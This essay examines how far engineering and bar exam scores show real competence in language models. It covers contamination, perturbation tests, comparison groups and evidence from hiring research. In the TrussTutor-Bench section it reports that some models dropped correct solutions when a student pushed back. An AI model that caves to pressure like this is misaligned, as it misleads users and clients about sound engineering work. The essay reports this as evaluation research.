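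The volunteers' scores may also reflect a lack of effort. At the pace of the FE exam, 126 questions take about six hours. The volunteers had no time limit, but they may not have been willing to spend that long, since nothing in their careers depended on the result. Tian and colleagues discarded some answer sheets that were the wrong length or contained options that were not on the paper, which suggests that at least some volunteers were not trying very hard. Others may have been careless in ways that could not be detected. The undergraduates who scored about 25% may have known almost no mechanics, or they may have picked answers without trying to solve the problems.

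When people make little effort, their scores fall and the model looks better by comparison. The mining students had more reason to try, because their scores came from the gradebook of a course they were taking. But they took the assessment online, in the academic years when ChatGPT was new. If any sittings were unsupervised, some students may have used notes or a chatbot, which would have inflated the human scores.

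The order of the answer options on the mechanics exam favoured people over the GPT models. The correct answer was more often B or C than A or D, and people who didn't know an answer also tended to pick B or C. The researchers shuffled the options for the models, so the models couldn't benefit from this pattern. The advantage can't have been worth much, given how badly the weakest group did.

Prompts matter more. In the mechanics study, the model generally did better when the prompt told it which branch of mechanics the question belonged to, and when it was asked to explain its reasoning before answering. For the headline comparison, Tian and colleagues pooled GPT-4's results over all three ways of describing the subject rather than picking its best score, but they gave Claude 2.1 only the most helpful kind of prompt.

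*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) reports GPT-4's scores on university courses under eight prompting strategies. In a computer science course with 223 open-answer questions, the scores ranged from 68.5% to 74.3%, depending on the strategy. Taking the best of the eight results on each question would give 89.4%, but that requires someone who already knows the right answers, and a user with a real question doesn't have such a person. A researcher who tries many prompts on the exam itself and reports only the best score is also using the right answers to select results, though to a lesser extent. It is fairer to choose a prompt using other questions and then run the exam once with it.

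If anything, Arranz underestimated the models. Arranz used a single line to ask them for the letter of each answer and did not ask them to reason first. As Arranz notes, the scores are therefore not the most these models could achieve.

*A Comprehensive Benchmark and Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the prompt part of the experiment. It introduces a set of engineering questions called EngiBench-QA, with a smaller set, EngiBench-Mini, for comparing models with human experts. The prompt leads the model through steps meant to mirror an engineer's: break the problem down, apply the relevant knowledge, analyse, and check the result. The abstract reports better accuracy than with ordinary prompts and "strong alignment with expert-level reasoning". It doesn't give scores for the experts, and alignment is a vaguer claim than equal accuracy, since a model can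 follow an expert's steps and still get the number wrong. It also lists open-ended design, complex simulation and overconfidence as remaining problems. (This is a different work from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EngiBench*, who test models on engineering problems with uncertainty and context.)

### The ninetieth percentile of whom?

The choice of people to compare a model with can change the result, even when the samples are large and the model's score stays the same. The best example comes from law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298.

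In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martinez asked who those test takers were. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. A score near 298 reaches about the 90th percentile on a chart from a similar exam, the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general.

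Martinez then kept GPT-4's score as it was and changed the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume that scores follow a bell curve and infer the spread from published statistics, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The overall drop is much too large to come from errors in these estimates. GPT-4 scored near the top of a group made up mostly of people who had already failed the exam once, and slightly below the middle of those who qualified as lawyers.

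The question format matters as much as the comparison group. Among people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 was well above the middle on multiple choice and close to the bottom on essays. Martinez doubts even the essay score, because the people who graded GPT-4's essays did not follow the official procedure. A comparison that used only the multiple-choice half would have missed the weakness on essays. Every engineering study in this section that compared models with people used multiple choice.

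Engineering exams also have repeat takers, who pass the machine design PE exam much less often than first-time takers do. A model would therefore very likely rank higher among everyone who took that exam than among those who passed, who are the people whose work it might take over.

### A fairer comparison, and the case for breadth

A firm that wants to know whether a model knows more mechanics than its engineers should test engineers like its own, since students and faculty are a different population. If their scores vary about as much as the mining students' did, testing 20 engineers would give an average accurate to within about 5 points, and testing 50 would narrow that to about 3. The firm should give them a reason to try, such as payment for correct answers. Everyone should get the same handbook and standards, and a second round without them would show how much the books help. The questions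 should be new, and the firm should settle on a prompt before anyone sees the model's marks.

The firm should also look at each subject separately and compare the model with the best engineer in that subject as well as with the average. It could let a few engineers confer, as they do at work. Some questions should require written answers. Whoever publishes the result should give every person's score, so that readers can see whether anyone scored near the average.

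None of the studies above does all of this. Arranz includes enough people, and they had some reason to try. Holmes and colleagues tested qualified professionals and looked at what they could do as a group. The organisation best placed to do better is NCEES, which keeps its questions secret, gives every candidate a handbook, and has hundreds of people per exam who badly want to pass. It could run a model on a live paper and report where the score falls among first-time takers and among those who passed. This would remove most of the problems described here, though it wouldn't compare the model with senior engineers, because most of the candidates would be near the start of their careers.

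The model's breadth is useful at work, which answers part of this criticism. In the example of the three specialists, that breadth looks almost like an artifact of averaging, but real problems often span several subjects. Someone asked about a noisy pump may need to understand vibration, fluids and fatigue, and a small firm may employ one engineer who knows only one of these well. A firm has the team that scores 95% only if it pays for three specialists and all three are free when the problem comes up.

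In the same invented example, the model's breadth raises an engineer's overall score. An engineer who relies on their own knowledge in their own subject (95%) and on the model in the other two (75%) gets about 82% overall, compared with 65% for the engineer alone and 75% for the model alone. If the model scored 90% in every subject, together they would get about 92%, which is close to the full team's score and would probably cost a good deal less.

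This benefit depends on two things that the exams don't measure. The engineer has to notice when a question falls outside their own subject, which is harder without the subject headings an exam provides. They also need a way to catch the model's mistakes in the subjects where they are least able to judge its answers. Asking the model again may not be enough. GPT-4 got 14 of the 100 questions in the radiation physics exam wrong on all five attempts, and a physicist who checked those answers by repeating the question would have had no warning.

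## Experiments that change the questions: how much is recall

People often dismiss a model's exam score as just recall. Some mean that engineering exams mostly test memory, so a model trained on many textbooks is bound to do well. Others mean that the model saw the questions in its training data and is repeating the answers. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, the training data may include a worked solution to a question that takes six steps of calculation, and a model may work out something that most students would have memorized.

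### What the questions require

Teachers often sort exam questions with Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels, from remembering a fact through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating something new. "State Hooke's law" is at the bottom, and "design a bracket for this load" is at the top. *Before Detection* (Rabb, 2026) applied the taxonomy to 21 control engineering questions. Independent reviewers gave each question a level, and three models, including ChatGPT-5.2, answered all of them. Rabb expected the models to do worse at the higher levels, but the abstract gives no scores. On Arranz's mining exam, most models were not clearly worse at application than at recall.

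Exams vary a lot in how much they rely on memory. Tian and colleagues' mechanics exam can fairly be called "mostly recall", but the licensing exams can't. Naser and colleagues print four questions adapted from practice papers, none of which can be answered just by remembering a fact: the area under a cubic curve, the combined effect of three forces, the reason a batch of concrete is unsatisfactory, and the greatest bending stress in a beam.

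The concrete question comes closest to testing only recall. The candidate needs two rules from the American concrete code: the average of any three consecutive strength tests must reach the specified strength, and no single test may fall more than 500 psi below it. But the candidate still has to check five test results against both rules. In the beam question, the beam carries one load spread along its length and another at the middle, so the candidate has to find the bending moment from each, add them, convert feet to inches and calculate how much the section's shape resists bending.

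These are mostly "apply" questions on Bloom's scale, and they are fairly routine, since a question that candidates must finish in a few minutes can't contain many surprises. Someone who has practised will recognise the type and know which handbook page to open. Answering them takes more than recall, but less than producing an original design.

A question's level on the scale also depends on who is answering. A reviewer who labels the beam question "apply" is thinking of a typical student, who has seen similar beams but not this one. A student who solved the same beam last week can remember the answer. A model's training data may include a large share of all published mechanics problems, so a reviewer's label is weak evidence of whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

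### Remembered answers and remembered methods

Contamination of the training data with test questions can help a model recall answers or learn methods. For the steel beam with a 20 kN load at the middle of a 4 m span, where the greatest stress is 50 MPa, a model that has stored the question and its answer can return "50 MPa" without calculating anything. A model that has absorbed hundreds of worked solutions may have learned the method instead, and it then has to do the calculation. Both have benefited from their training data, but we also hope students will learn the method from their homework.

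Changing the question can tell these apart. If the load rises to 30 kN, the stress becomes 75 MPa, so the stored answer is wrong but the method still works. If the load stays at 20 kN but moves to 1 m from one support, the stress falls to 37.5 MPa. The formula PL/4 no longer applies, and the bending moment under the load is now Pab/L, where a and b are the distances from the load to the two supports. A model that had learned only the formula for a central load would get this wrong. Changing the numbers therefore reveals stored answers, and changing the arrangement of loads and supports also reveals methods that a model has learned too rigidly.

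Tests that alter known questions in this way are called perturbation tests. Researchers need them because companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a question was in it. A common tool is the symbolic template, which *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes as a problem with blanks for names and numbers, limits on what can fill them, and a procedure for computing the answer. One template can generate thousands of versions of the beam question, each with its own answer.

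A model's accuracy may fall on the altered questions because it had stored the original answers, but also because the new numbers are more awkward, the new wording is less clear, or the new answer key contains mistakes. Any of the last three would lower the score even of a model that had never seen the originals. If accuracy holds, the model was not relying on stored answers, though it may still know only the standard solution methods.

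### Published problems, rewritten

Zhou and colleagues built EngiBench from about 1,700 problems at three levels, which they illustrate with a drone example. At Level 1, the drone draws 200 W for 30 minutes and the model has to find the energy used, which takes one formula. At Level 2, the model has to work out whether the battery will last for a 6 km trip whose first half is uphill. At Level 3, it has to design a delivery system that balances range, payload and cost.

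The problems at the first two levels came from university materials and widely used public test sets, so there was a real risk that models had already seen them in training. Zhou and colleagues note that when researchers wrote new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public set, scores fell by up to 8%.

For each problem at these levels, Zhou and colleagues made an altered version with new wording, new numbers or both. They then made a version of the altered problem that also supplied the relevant formulas and constants, and another that removed the engineering and left only the mathematics. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found these average accuracies:

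| Version of the problem | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| New wording or numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Altered, with formulas supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The models scored 1.4 points lower on the changed questions at Level 1 and 5 points lower at Level 2. Even if stored answers explained the whole 5-point drop, they would account for only about one in thirteen of the models' correct answers at Level 2.

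Memorized answers probably explain less of the fall than that. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write the altered versions and told it to make the answer as difficult as possible while keeping it correct. People checked the results, but a correct problem can still be harder than the one it replaced. Part of the fall may therefore come from added difficulty, which would also have affected a model with no memory of the originals.

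The drop in scores also varied widely between models. At Level 2, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 points and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 9.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many models rely on superficial patterns. That is plausible for the small models, but it doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The version with formulas gives a rough idea of how much a reference handbook would help a model. Supplying the formulas raised average accuracy by 4 points at Level 1 and 7 points at Level 2. A real handbook would probably help less, because the models would have to find the right formula among hundreds instead of receiving only the ones they needed.

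Reducing the problems to mathematics raised scores the most, by almost 18 points at Level 2. Zhou and colleagues infer that models struggle less with calculation than with turning a description into equations. But the reduction can solve much of the problem for the model. In one of their examples, the model must estimate the length of a platform 2 m wide that sinks 0.01 m into water under a 60 kg load. The mathematical version is "Let x = 60 / (2 * 0.01 * 1000). Find the result." The physics is already done, and the model only has to divide 60 by 20.

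Level 3 has 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling contests held between 2010 and 2024. Models averaged 5.66 out of 10 on the original problems and 5.62 on rewritten versions, and Zhou and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the models had not trained on these problems. This is weak evidence, because the rewrite kept all the numbers and the logic, so a model that had learned from the winning entries could still recognise the problem.

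The human entries in the comparison averaged 8.55 on the original problems, well ahead of every model. But these were award-winning entries, marked under a scheme based on the contests' official one. They had already done well under much the same criteria, so the typical contestant would have scored lower.

### A wrong horizontal force and a nearly right answer

A mark for the final answer does not show whether the working was sound. For example, in one question from Naser and colleagues' paper, the candidate has to find the size of the combined force when forces of 2 N at 115 degrees, 4.13 N at 90 degrees and 1.15 N at 5 degrees act in the same plane.

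The standard method splits each force into a horizontal part (size times cosine of the angle) and a vertical part (size times sine), then adds up each kind:

| Force | Horizontal, correct | Vertical, correct | Horizontal, GPT-4 | Vertical, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N at 115° | −0.85 | 1.81 | −1.81 | 1.91 |
| 4.13 N at 90° | 0 | 4.13 | 0 | 4.13 |
| 1.15 N at 5° | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
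| Total | 0.30 | 6.04 | −0.67 | 6.14 |

The combined force is √(0.30² + 6.04²), or 6.05 N. GPT-4's printed solution gives 6.17 N, only 2% too high. But its horizontal total has the wrong sign and is more than twice the correct size, so the combined force leans left when it should lean right.

The final answer hardly changes because the combined force is almost vertical. Squaring the horizontal total of −0.67 adds only 0.45 to a sum of about 38. Anyone who checked the working would have noticed the problem early, since horizontal and vertical parts of 1.81 and 1.91 make a force of about 2.6 N, not the 2 N in the question.

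On a multiple-choice paper that asks for the nearest value, 6.17 N would earn the mark unless the options were very close together. EngiBench allows a 2% error in complex calculations, so the answer could narrowly pass there. It would fail the truss test by Apostolakis and colleagues, which allows about 1%. An engineer who used these totals to design a sideways brace for a real structure might put it on the wrong side.

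Naser and colleagues don't say how they marked this question, and some of the wrong components may come from the values they changed to disguise it. The solution is still a fair example of how much a marker can miss by checking only the final answer.

### Fresh numbers and marks for the working

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) tried in *EngTrace* to address both memorized answers and faulty working. They first released their test as EngChain, which had 90 symbolic templates in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. A program filled each template with 15 sets of numbers, making 1,350 problems, and wrote a full solution to each.

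The best models got 63.1% of the final answers right. A program also compared each step of a model's solution with the reference solution, and no model scored above 20% on the combined measure of how many steps matched. Gull and colleagues concluded that models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

Their follow-up undermines that conclusion. They had GPT-4o examine all 4,118 mismatched steps in the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it classified 74% as valid alternatives. Engineers can often solve a problem in several ways, but the program marked down every method except its own.

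By October 2026, the test had 150 templates, including some for civil and industrial engineering, and a different way of marking the working. The new program looks for the important intermediate values and recalculates any arithmetic that the model shows. Another model judges the values that the program can't find. Three engineers rejected 15 templates that a panel of language models had passed, then approved every template in the test.

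DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% on final answers and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, both without tools or a handbook. The lowest of the eleven main models, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 63.1%, because the templates, marking and answer-length limits all changed. But a model can't get 98.8% on freshly generated numbers by repeating stored answers. Gull and colleagues also reworded 275 of the problems, and no model's score changed significantly.

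Testing 15 versions of each template shows how reliably a model solves a single type of problem. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% overall but got all 15 versions right on only 72% of the templates, and gpt-oss-20b did so on 31%. Yet no model failed every version of more than five templates, so the models nearly always had a method that could work but sometimes applied it incorrectly. An exam with one question of each type would give a model full marks on many types of problem that it sometimes gets wrong.

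The experts who examined the wrong answers attributed most of them to calculation errors. Conceptual errors were less common, especially on easy problems. In contrast, GPT-4o had classified most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's genuine errors in the first release as conceptual. The changes in judge, models and problems could all have contributed to this difference.

Correct answers contained slips too. The program flagged a faulty calculation in 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. Almost all the flags an expert reviewed marked real slips, though some may have been harmless, such as a badly rounded figure. The real rate of faulty working is probably higher, because in a separate set of 300 responses, Gull and colleagues' checks caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts found behind correct answers.

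Random numbers may also make a model look more robust than it is. Mondorf and colleagues used templates from school arithmetic, finance and EngTrace to search for the versions of a problem that were hardest for a given model. They changed one name or number at a time and kept the changes that moved the model's response furthest from its correct responses to other versions. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much with these versions as with random ones.

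The models tested were older and mostly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. An exam is also closer to a random sample than to a deliberate search for weak spots. Still, a firm that uses a model for thousands of calculations will by chance use some combinations of numbers that the model gets wrong, without knowing which ones.

### Diagrams, answer options and web searches

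In Culleton and Chang's statics experiment, ChatGPT-5 dropped from 25 correct answers to 17 when diagrams replaced text. The researchers then changed the forces, moments and distances in the diagrams, and ChatGPT-5 answered 15 correctly.

Changing the numbers therefore lowered the score by two questions, while diagrams had lowered it by eight. ChatGPT-5 got two fewer conceptual questions and two fewer direct calculations right, but its correct answers on multi-step questions rose from four to six. With so few questions, that pattern is probably mostly chance. Culleton and Chang concluded that changing the numbers had no significant effect on how ChatGPT interpreted the diagrams.

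ChatGPT's perfect score on text is less impressive because it had generated the questions itself. The researchers asked it for new questions until it began to repeat itself, reasoning that these would resemble its training data. Google's Gemini got only 15 of the same 25 right as text, missing all ten that needed several steps. The set was therefore a good test of whether ChatGPT could handle familiar problems in a new format, but a poor way to compare it with another model.

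Some models now have less trouble with diagrams. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on mechanics problems that could be solved only by reading the diagram. A weakness that appears when researchers change the format of a question may therefore be limited to one generation of models.

The largest published test of how answer options affect scores in engineering comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. EPRI had 94 specialists write and review questions in 35 areas of power engineering. In its *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), leading models scored 83% to 86% on multiple-choice questions. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 27 points, and the top models got only 46% to 71% of the expert-level questions right.

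Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give results for four models, with harder questions counting for more:

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

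With web search, the four models tied on multiple choice, but when the answer options were removed, Grok 4 scored 11 points below the next-lowest model. A utility that chose between them on the multiple-choice scores would have missed this difference.

Lucky guesses explain little of the fall. With four options, a model that knows 83% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 87%, only 4 points more. The options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants, let a model rule out implausible answers, and reveal a slip when the calculated value isn't among them. Remi Raphael, EPRI's chief AI officer, warns that the multiple-choice scores benefit from the format and don't necessarily represent proficiency.

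Some of the fall may come from the way EPRI ran the test. It turned only a subset of the questions into open ones (EPRI, 2026), and that subset may have been harder than the rest. Open answers are also harder to mark. According to EPRI Journal, software marked them, with optional specialist review for difficult or high-stakes cases, so some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly may have lost marks.

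People would also do worse without answer options, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The fall in scores therefore doesn't reveal a weakness that only models have. It also isn't good evidence of contamination, because a model that had memorised a question and the text of its answer could often still give that answer without the options.

Web search raised the multiple-choice scores by only 2% to 4%, and EPRI warns that it sometimes brought in misleading material. A human candidate would expect to gain much more from internet access in a closed-book exam. The small gain fits the idea that models lose very little under a closed-book rule. It also suggests that most of the models' remaining errors on these questions did not come from missing facts that a quick search could supply.

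### Textbook trusses and new ones

Writing new problems is a more direct check for stored answers than altering old ones. Apostolakis and colleagues wrote 102 of the 200 truss problems in TrussTutor-Bench, 25 by hand and 77 with computer-drawn figures in 30 styles, and took the other 98 from six textbooks. Two independent methods had to agree on the forces in every truss, and a person then checked the problem. The researchers have published only five examples, to keep the rest out of future training data.

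Overall scores ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%. Ten of the thirteen models did better on the textbook problems than on the new ones, but the median gap was only 1.8 points. The largest gap was 9.0 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Claude Opus 5 did 5.3 points better on the new problems.

A gap for a single model is hard to interpret. With about 100 problems of each kind, the standard error on the gap is around 4 points for a model that solves 90% and 6 or 7 points for one that solves 70%. Even the 9-point gap could be due to chance, or to the new problems being slightly harder. But the best models' scores did not fall sharply on the new problems, as they would have if the models had been relying on stored answers.

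Leading models now solve new mechanics problems, so recall of stored answers can't explain their exam scores. They have learned the standard methods from their training data, and a new truss problem calls for the same methods as an old one. A student who passes a statics exam also relies on learned methods, because the examiner has usually changed only the truss.

Apostolakis and colleagues also tested whether the models could judge someone else's work. They generated student-style solutions and put one error into some of them. The errors were wrong signs in the moment balance in one set and swapped tension and compression in another. The models flagged the faulty work and identified the step with the error in 90.4% to 100% of cases.

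Finding these errors was easier than checking real calculations, because the solutions were neatly typed in numbered steps, with a diagram for each part of the analysis. The moment error was always in the first step and the tension error was almost always in the second, so a model could find the right step partly by guessing. A real student's work may also skip steps or contain several mistakes that affect each other.

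The models differed much more when the work was correct and the student insisted that it was wrong. The student wrote that friends, professors and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with the result, and asked the model to find the mistake. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%.

Some of these failures might have occurred because the model couldn't solve the problem itself. Apostolakis and colleagues therefore looked separately at the problems each model had solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected correct work on 1.6% of them, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 50.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved 92% of all the problems, rejected correct work on about a quarter of those it had solved.

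The wording of the message may not explain all of this. Some models may be too ready to find fault whatever the student says, and the researchers never tested for this by having the student ask neutrally about correct work. Either tendency would cause trouble in an engineering office, where a client or manager may push back on a sound calculation because the result is inconvenient. A model's score for solving trusses only roughly predicted how it responded to the pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving them but seventh at standing by correct work.

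Most models defended correct solutions to textbook problems more often than correct solutions to new ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the gap was 19.1 points. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may be firmer about problems they have seen before, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model will be easiest to talk out of a correct answer on problems that aren't in any textbook, which include most of the problems engineers are paid to solve.

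## What passing an exam shows about a human engineer

If a graduate could solve new mechanics problems as well as the leading models do, most employers would expect them to be a decent junior engineer. Psychologists have tested part of that expectation.

### From a survey to a pass mark

Every six to eight years, NCEES surveys engineers in each discipline about what their work requires. In the questionnaire for industrial engineers, NCEES (2026) calls this survey, the Professional Activities and Knowledge Study, "the first and most important step" in developing the exam. Respondents rate the importance of each area of knowledge, and NCEES uses the ratings to revise the exam's specifications. For the control systems exam, NCEES (2025) told respondents to think of a newly licensed engineer. For the structural exam, NCEES (2025) asked about the tasks and knowledge of a licensed engineer with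 four to six years of experience.

Eligibility varies by survey. Only licensed engineers can take the survey for the industrial PE exam, while the one for the industrial FE exam is also open to unlicensed faculty, according to an NCEES notice to Florida's engineers. The nuclear survey, which Nuclear News' *Engineers called to take NCEES survey* (2026) announced in April, is open to unlicensed engineers too and takes 20 to 40 minutes by NCEES's estimate. Eight exams were at some stage of this process in March, according to NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026).

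This is a sensible way to choose topics, and the exams probably test little that engineers never use. They still leave out abilities that don't suit the format, however highly engineers rate them. Engineers might report that they spend a lot of time negotiating with contractors, for example, but a six-minute question with one right answer can't reproduce a negotiation.

The pass mark is also modest by design. A report from the American Academy of Environmental Engineers and Scientists, attached to the same minutes, describes the licence as assuring "a basic level of competence", often called minimal competence. The academy estimates that about two-thirds of applicants with US engineering degrees complete the licensing process. It compares licensed engineers to primary care doctors and argues that engineering also needs something like the certificates that neurosurgeons earn later. The academy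 sells such a certificate, so it has an interest in the comparison. An exam meant to identify people below a basic level does not have to rank people well above that level accurately, so a score of 95% does not show that a model is a better engineer than a person who scores 75%.

### How well knowledge predicts performance

The surveys don't follow candidates into their jobs, so they can't show whether people with higher exam scores do better work. The closest large body of evidence comes from hiring research, in which psychologists have compared workers' scores on job-knowledge tests with their job performance.

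*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. One was the job knowledge test, which might ask a machinist about cutting tools or a chemist about basic organic chemistry. Scores on these tests had an average correlation of .48 with job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

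The standard figure is now lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), re-examined the evidence, and their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), puts the old and new estimates side by side:

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
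| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 |
| General mental ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 |

Many of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had overcorrected for a real problem. People who have been hired tend to have more similar scores than the people who applied, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers had measured this effect in studies of applicants and then applied the same large correction to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, who had been hired on some other basis and whose scores were nearly as spread out as those of applicants.

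The figure for job knowledge fell instead because Sackett and colleagues changed its source. Schmidt and Hunter's .48, which never included this correction, came from a 1972 report on jobs in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues used a broader review from 1993. In the 59 studies where the test matched the job, test scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at .31 on average. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at only about .60. Dividing .31 by √.60 gives .40, which estimates the correlation with an error-free rating. Supervisors agree even less about workers in complex jobs, which probably include most engineering.

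If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .40 means that people at the 84th percentile for job knowledge perform, on average, at about the 66th percentile. If two workers are picked at random, the one who knows more will be the better performer about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the old figure of .48, it would be 66%. The correlation also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below .23 in about one setting in ten, where the more knowledgeable worker would perform better at most about 57% of the time.

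Exam results help an employer choose among a hundred applicants, and few other measures predict job performance as well. But the relationship is loose, and someone who knows the material thoroughly can still be a mediocre engineer.

All of these correlations also come from people, and mostly from people who already had the job. They had been through school, had eyes and hands, and had worked among colleagues who corrected them. They had passed an interview and kept the job long enough for a supervisor to rate them. So .40 measures how much knowledge matters among people who can already do the work at least passably. It can't be carried over to a candidate who has the knowledge but none of this background.

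### What engineers learn outside the exam

Researchers have studied what experts have besides the right answers. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked doctoral students in physics and undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort textbook problems into groups with similar solutions. The undergraduates put spring problems in one group and sloping-plane problems in another, while the doctoral students grouped problems by principle, so a spring problem and a slope problem could belong together because conservation of energy solves both.

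On a familiar type of exam question, a student who thinks "spring, so use the spring formula" can get the same mark as one who sees that energy is conserved. The difference in their reasoning matters when a problem looks unlike anything in the textbook, or looks like a familiar type but isn't one.

For *Everyday Problem Solving in Engineering* (2006), David Jonassen, Johannes Strobel and Chwee Beng Lee interviewed practising engineers about problems they had worked on. The goals often conflicted, the information was spread among several people, and some of the constraints had nothing to do with engineering. Success might mean finishing on time or keeping the client happy. New difficulties turned up halfway through. Jonassen and colleagues concluded that learning to solve classroom problems doesn't necessarily prepare students for problems at work. So even human students who do well in exams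 still have a lot to learn.

Much of the remaining work involves other people. James Trevelyan, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, interviewed and observed engineers in Australia and South Asia over many years, and found that they spent around 60% of their time dealing with others. A large part of this was what Trevelyan calls technical coordination, which means getting people to do work properly and on time without formal authority over them. Many of the engineers didn't regard this as real engineering. Some didn't count checking other people's designs either, although a missed error can make a structure collapse.

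Some engineering knowledge never gets written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the general point that "we can know more than we can tell". Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, gives an example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In the 1930s, American aircraft makers learned to set rivets flush with a plane's skin to reduce drag. The principle was simple, but doing it well thousands of times per aircraft depended partly on manual skills that workers learned from each other on the shop floor.

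### Why the same score can support less

The argument against reading a model's pass in the same way as a person's has three premises:

1. The exam tests only part of what the job requires.
2. In people, the rest tends to accompany a pass, because the same years of study and work build both.
3. A model learns the exam material in another way, which need not give it the rest.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence of job-level competence for a model than for a person. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation from exam score to job performance has less support for a model.

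As an invented example, suppose that being one standard deviation above average in exam knowledge by itself improves an engineer's performance by 0.2 standard deviations, and that being one standard deviation above average in practical skill improves it by 0.4. Also suppose that engineers who are one standard deviation above average in knowledge are, on average, half a standard deviation above average in practical skill. Their expected performance is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 standard deviations above average, as a correlation of .40 would predict. Half of that advantage comes from practical skill, which the exam didn't test.

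A model with the same exam score also gets the 0.2, but the score doesn't indicate its practical skill. If that skill is two standard deviations below the average engineer's, the model's expected performance is 0.2 − 0.8, or 0.6 below average. If it is two standard deviations above, the expected performance is 0.2 + 0.8, or 1.0 above average.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument soon after GPT-4's launch in 2023, in "GPT-4 and professional benchmarks", a post in their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They wrote that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so the exams make them look more capable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles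 a lawyer's work. They wanted researchers to test models on real professional tasks instead, and to study professionals who use the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about memorisation has held up less well. They gave GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, easy problems from a programming contest site. It regularly solved those published before 5 September of that year and none of those published after 12 September, so they concluded that it had at least partly memorised the solutions. They added that even a question a model hasn't seen is probably similar to many that it has, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Memorised answers can't explain the best models' scores on Gull and colleagues' freshly generated problems. But those problems still belong to standard types, so the point about similar questions holds in a weaker form.

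The argument about what accompanies a human engineer's pass applies even if a model hasn't memorised the answers. A model could work out every answer from first principles without ever having experience of a drawing that turned out to be out of date.

Human candidates can also raise their scores by more than their competence improves. NCEES reports that candidates who buy and take its interactive practice exams pass more often, though it gives the figures only in general terms. Some of this is probably because more motivated candidates buy them. Some may come from practice at taking the exam, which helps much less with engineering work. Licensing boards can tolerate this because a candidate who crammed for the exam still needs about four years of experience to get a licence.

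### What knowledge does by itself

The best reply to this argument is that knowledge is a large part of skill, not just a sign of other abilities. Schmidt and Hunter reviewed research on why intelligent people do better at work and found that the main reason is that they learn the job faster and more fully, and this knowledge improves their performance. Intelligence also helps in ways that don't depend on job knowledge, but this effect was only about 20% as large as the effect through knowledge in jobs without supervisory duties, and about 50% as large in supervisory jobs.

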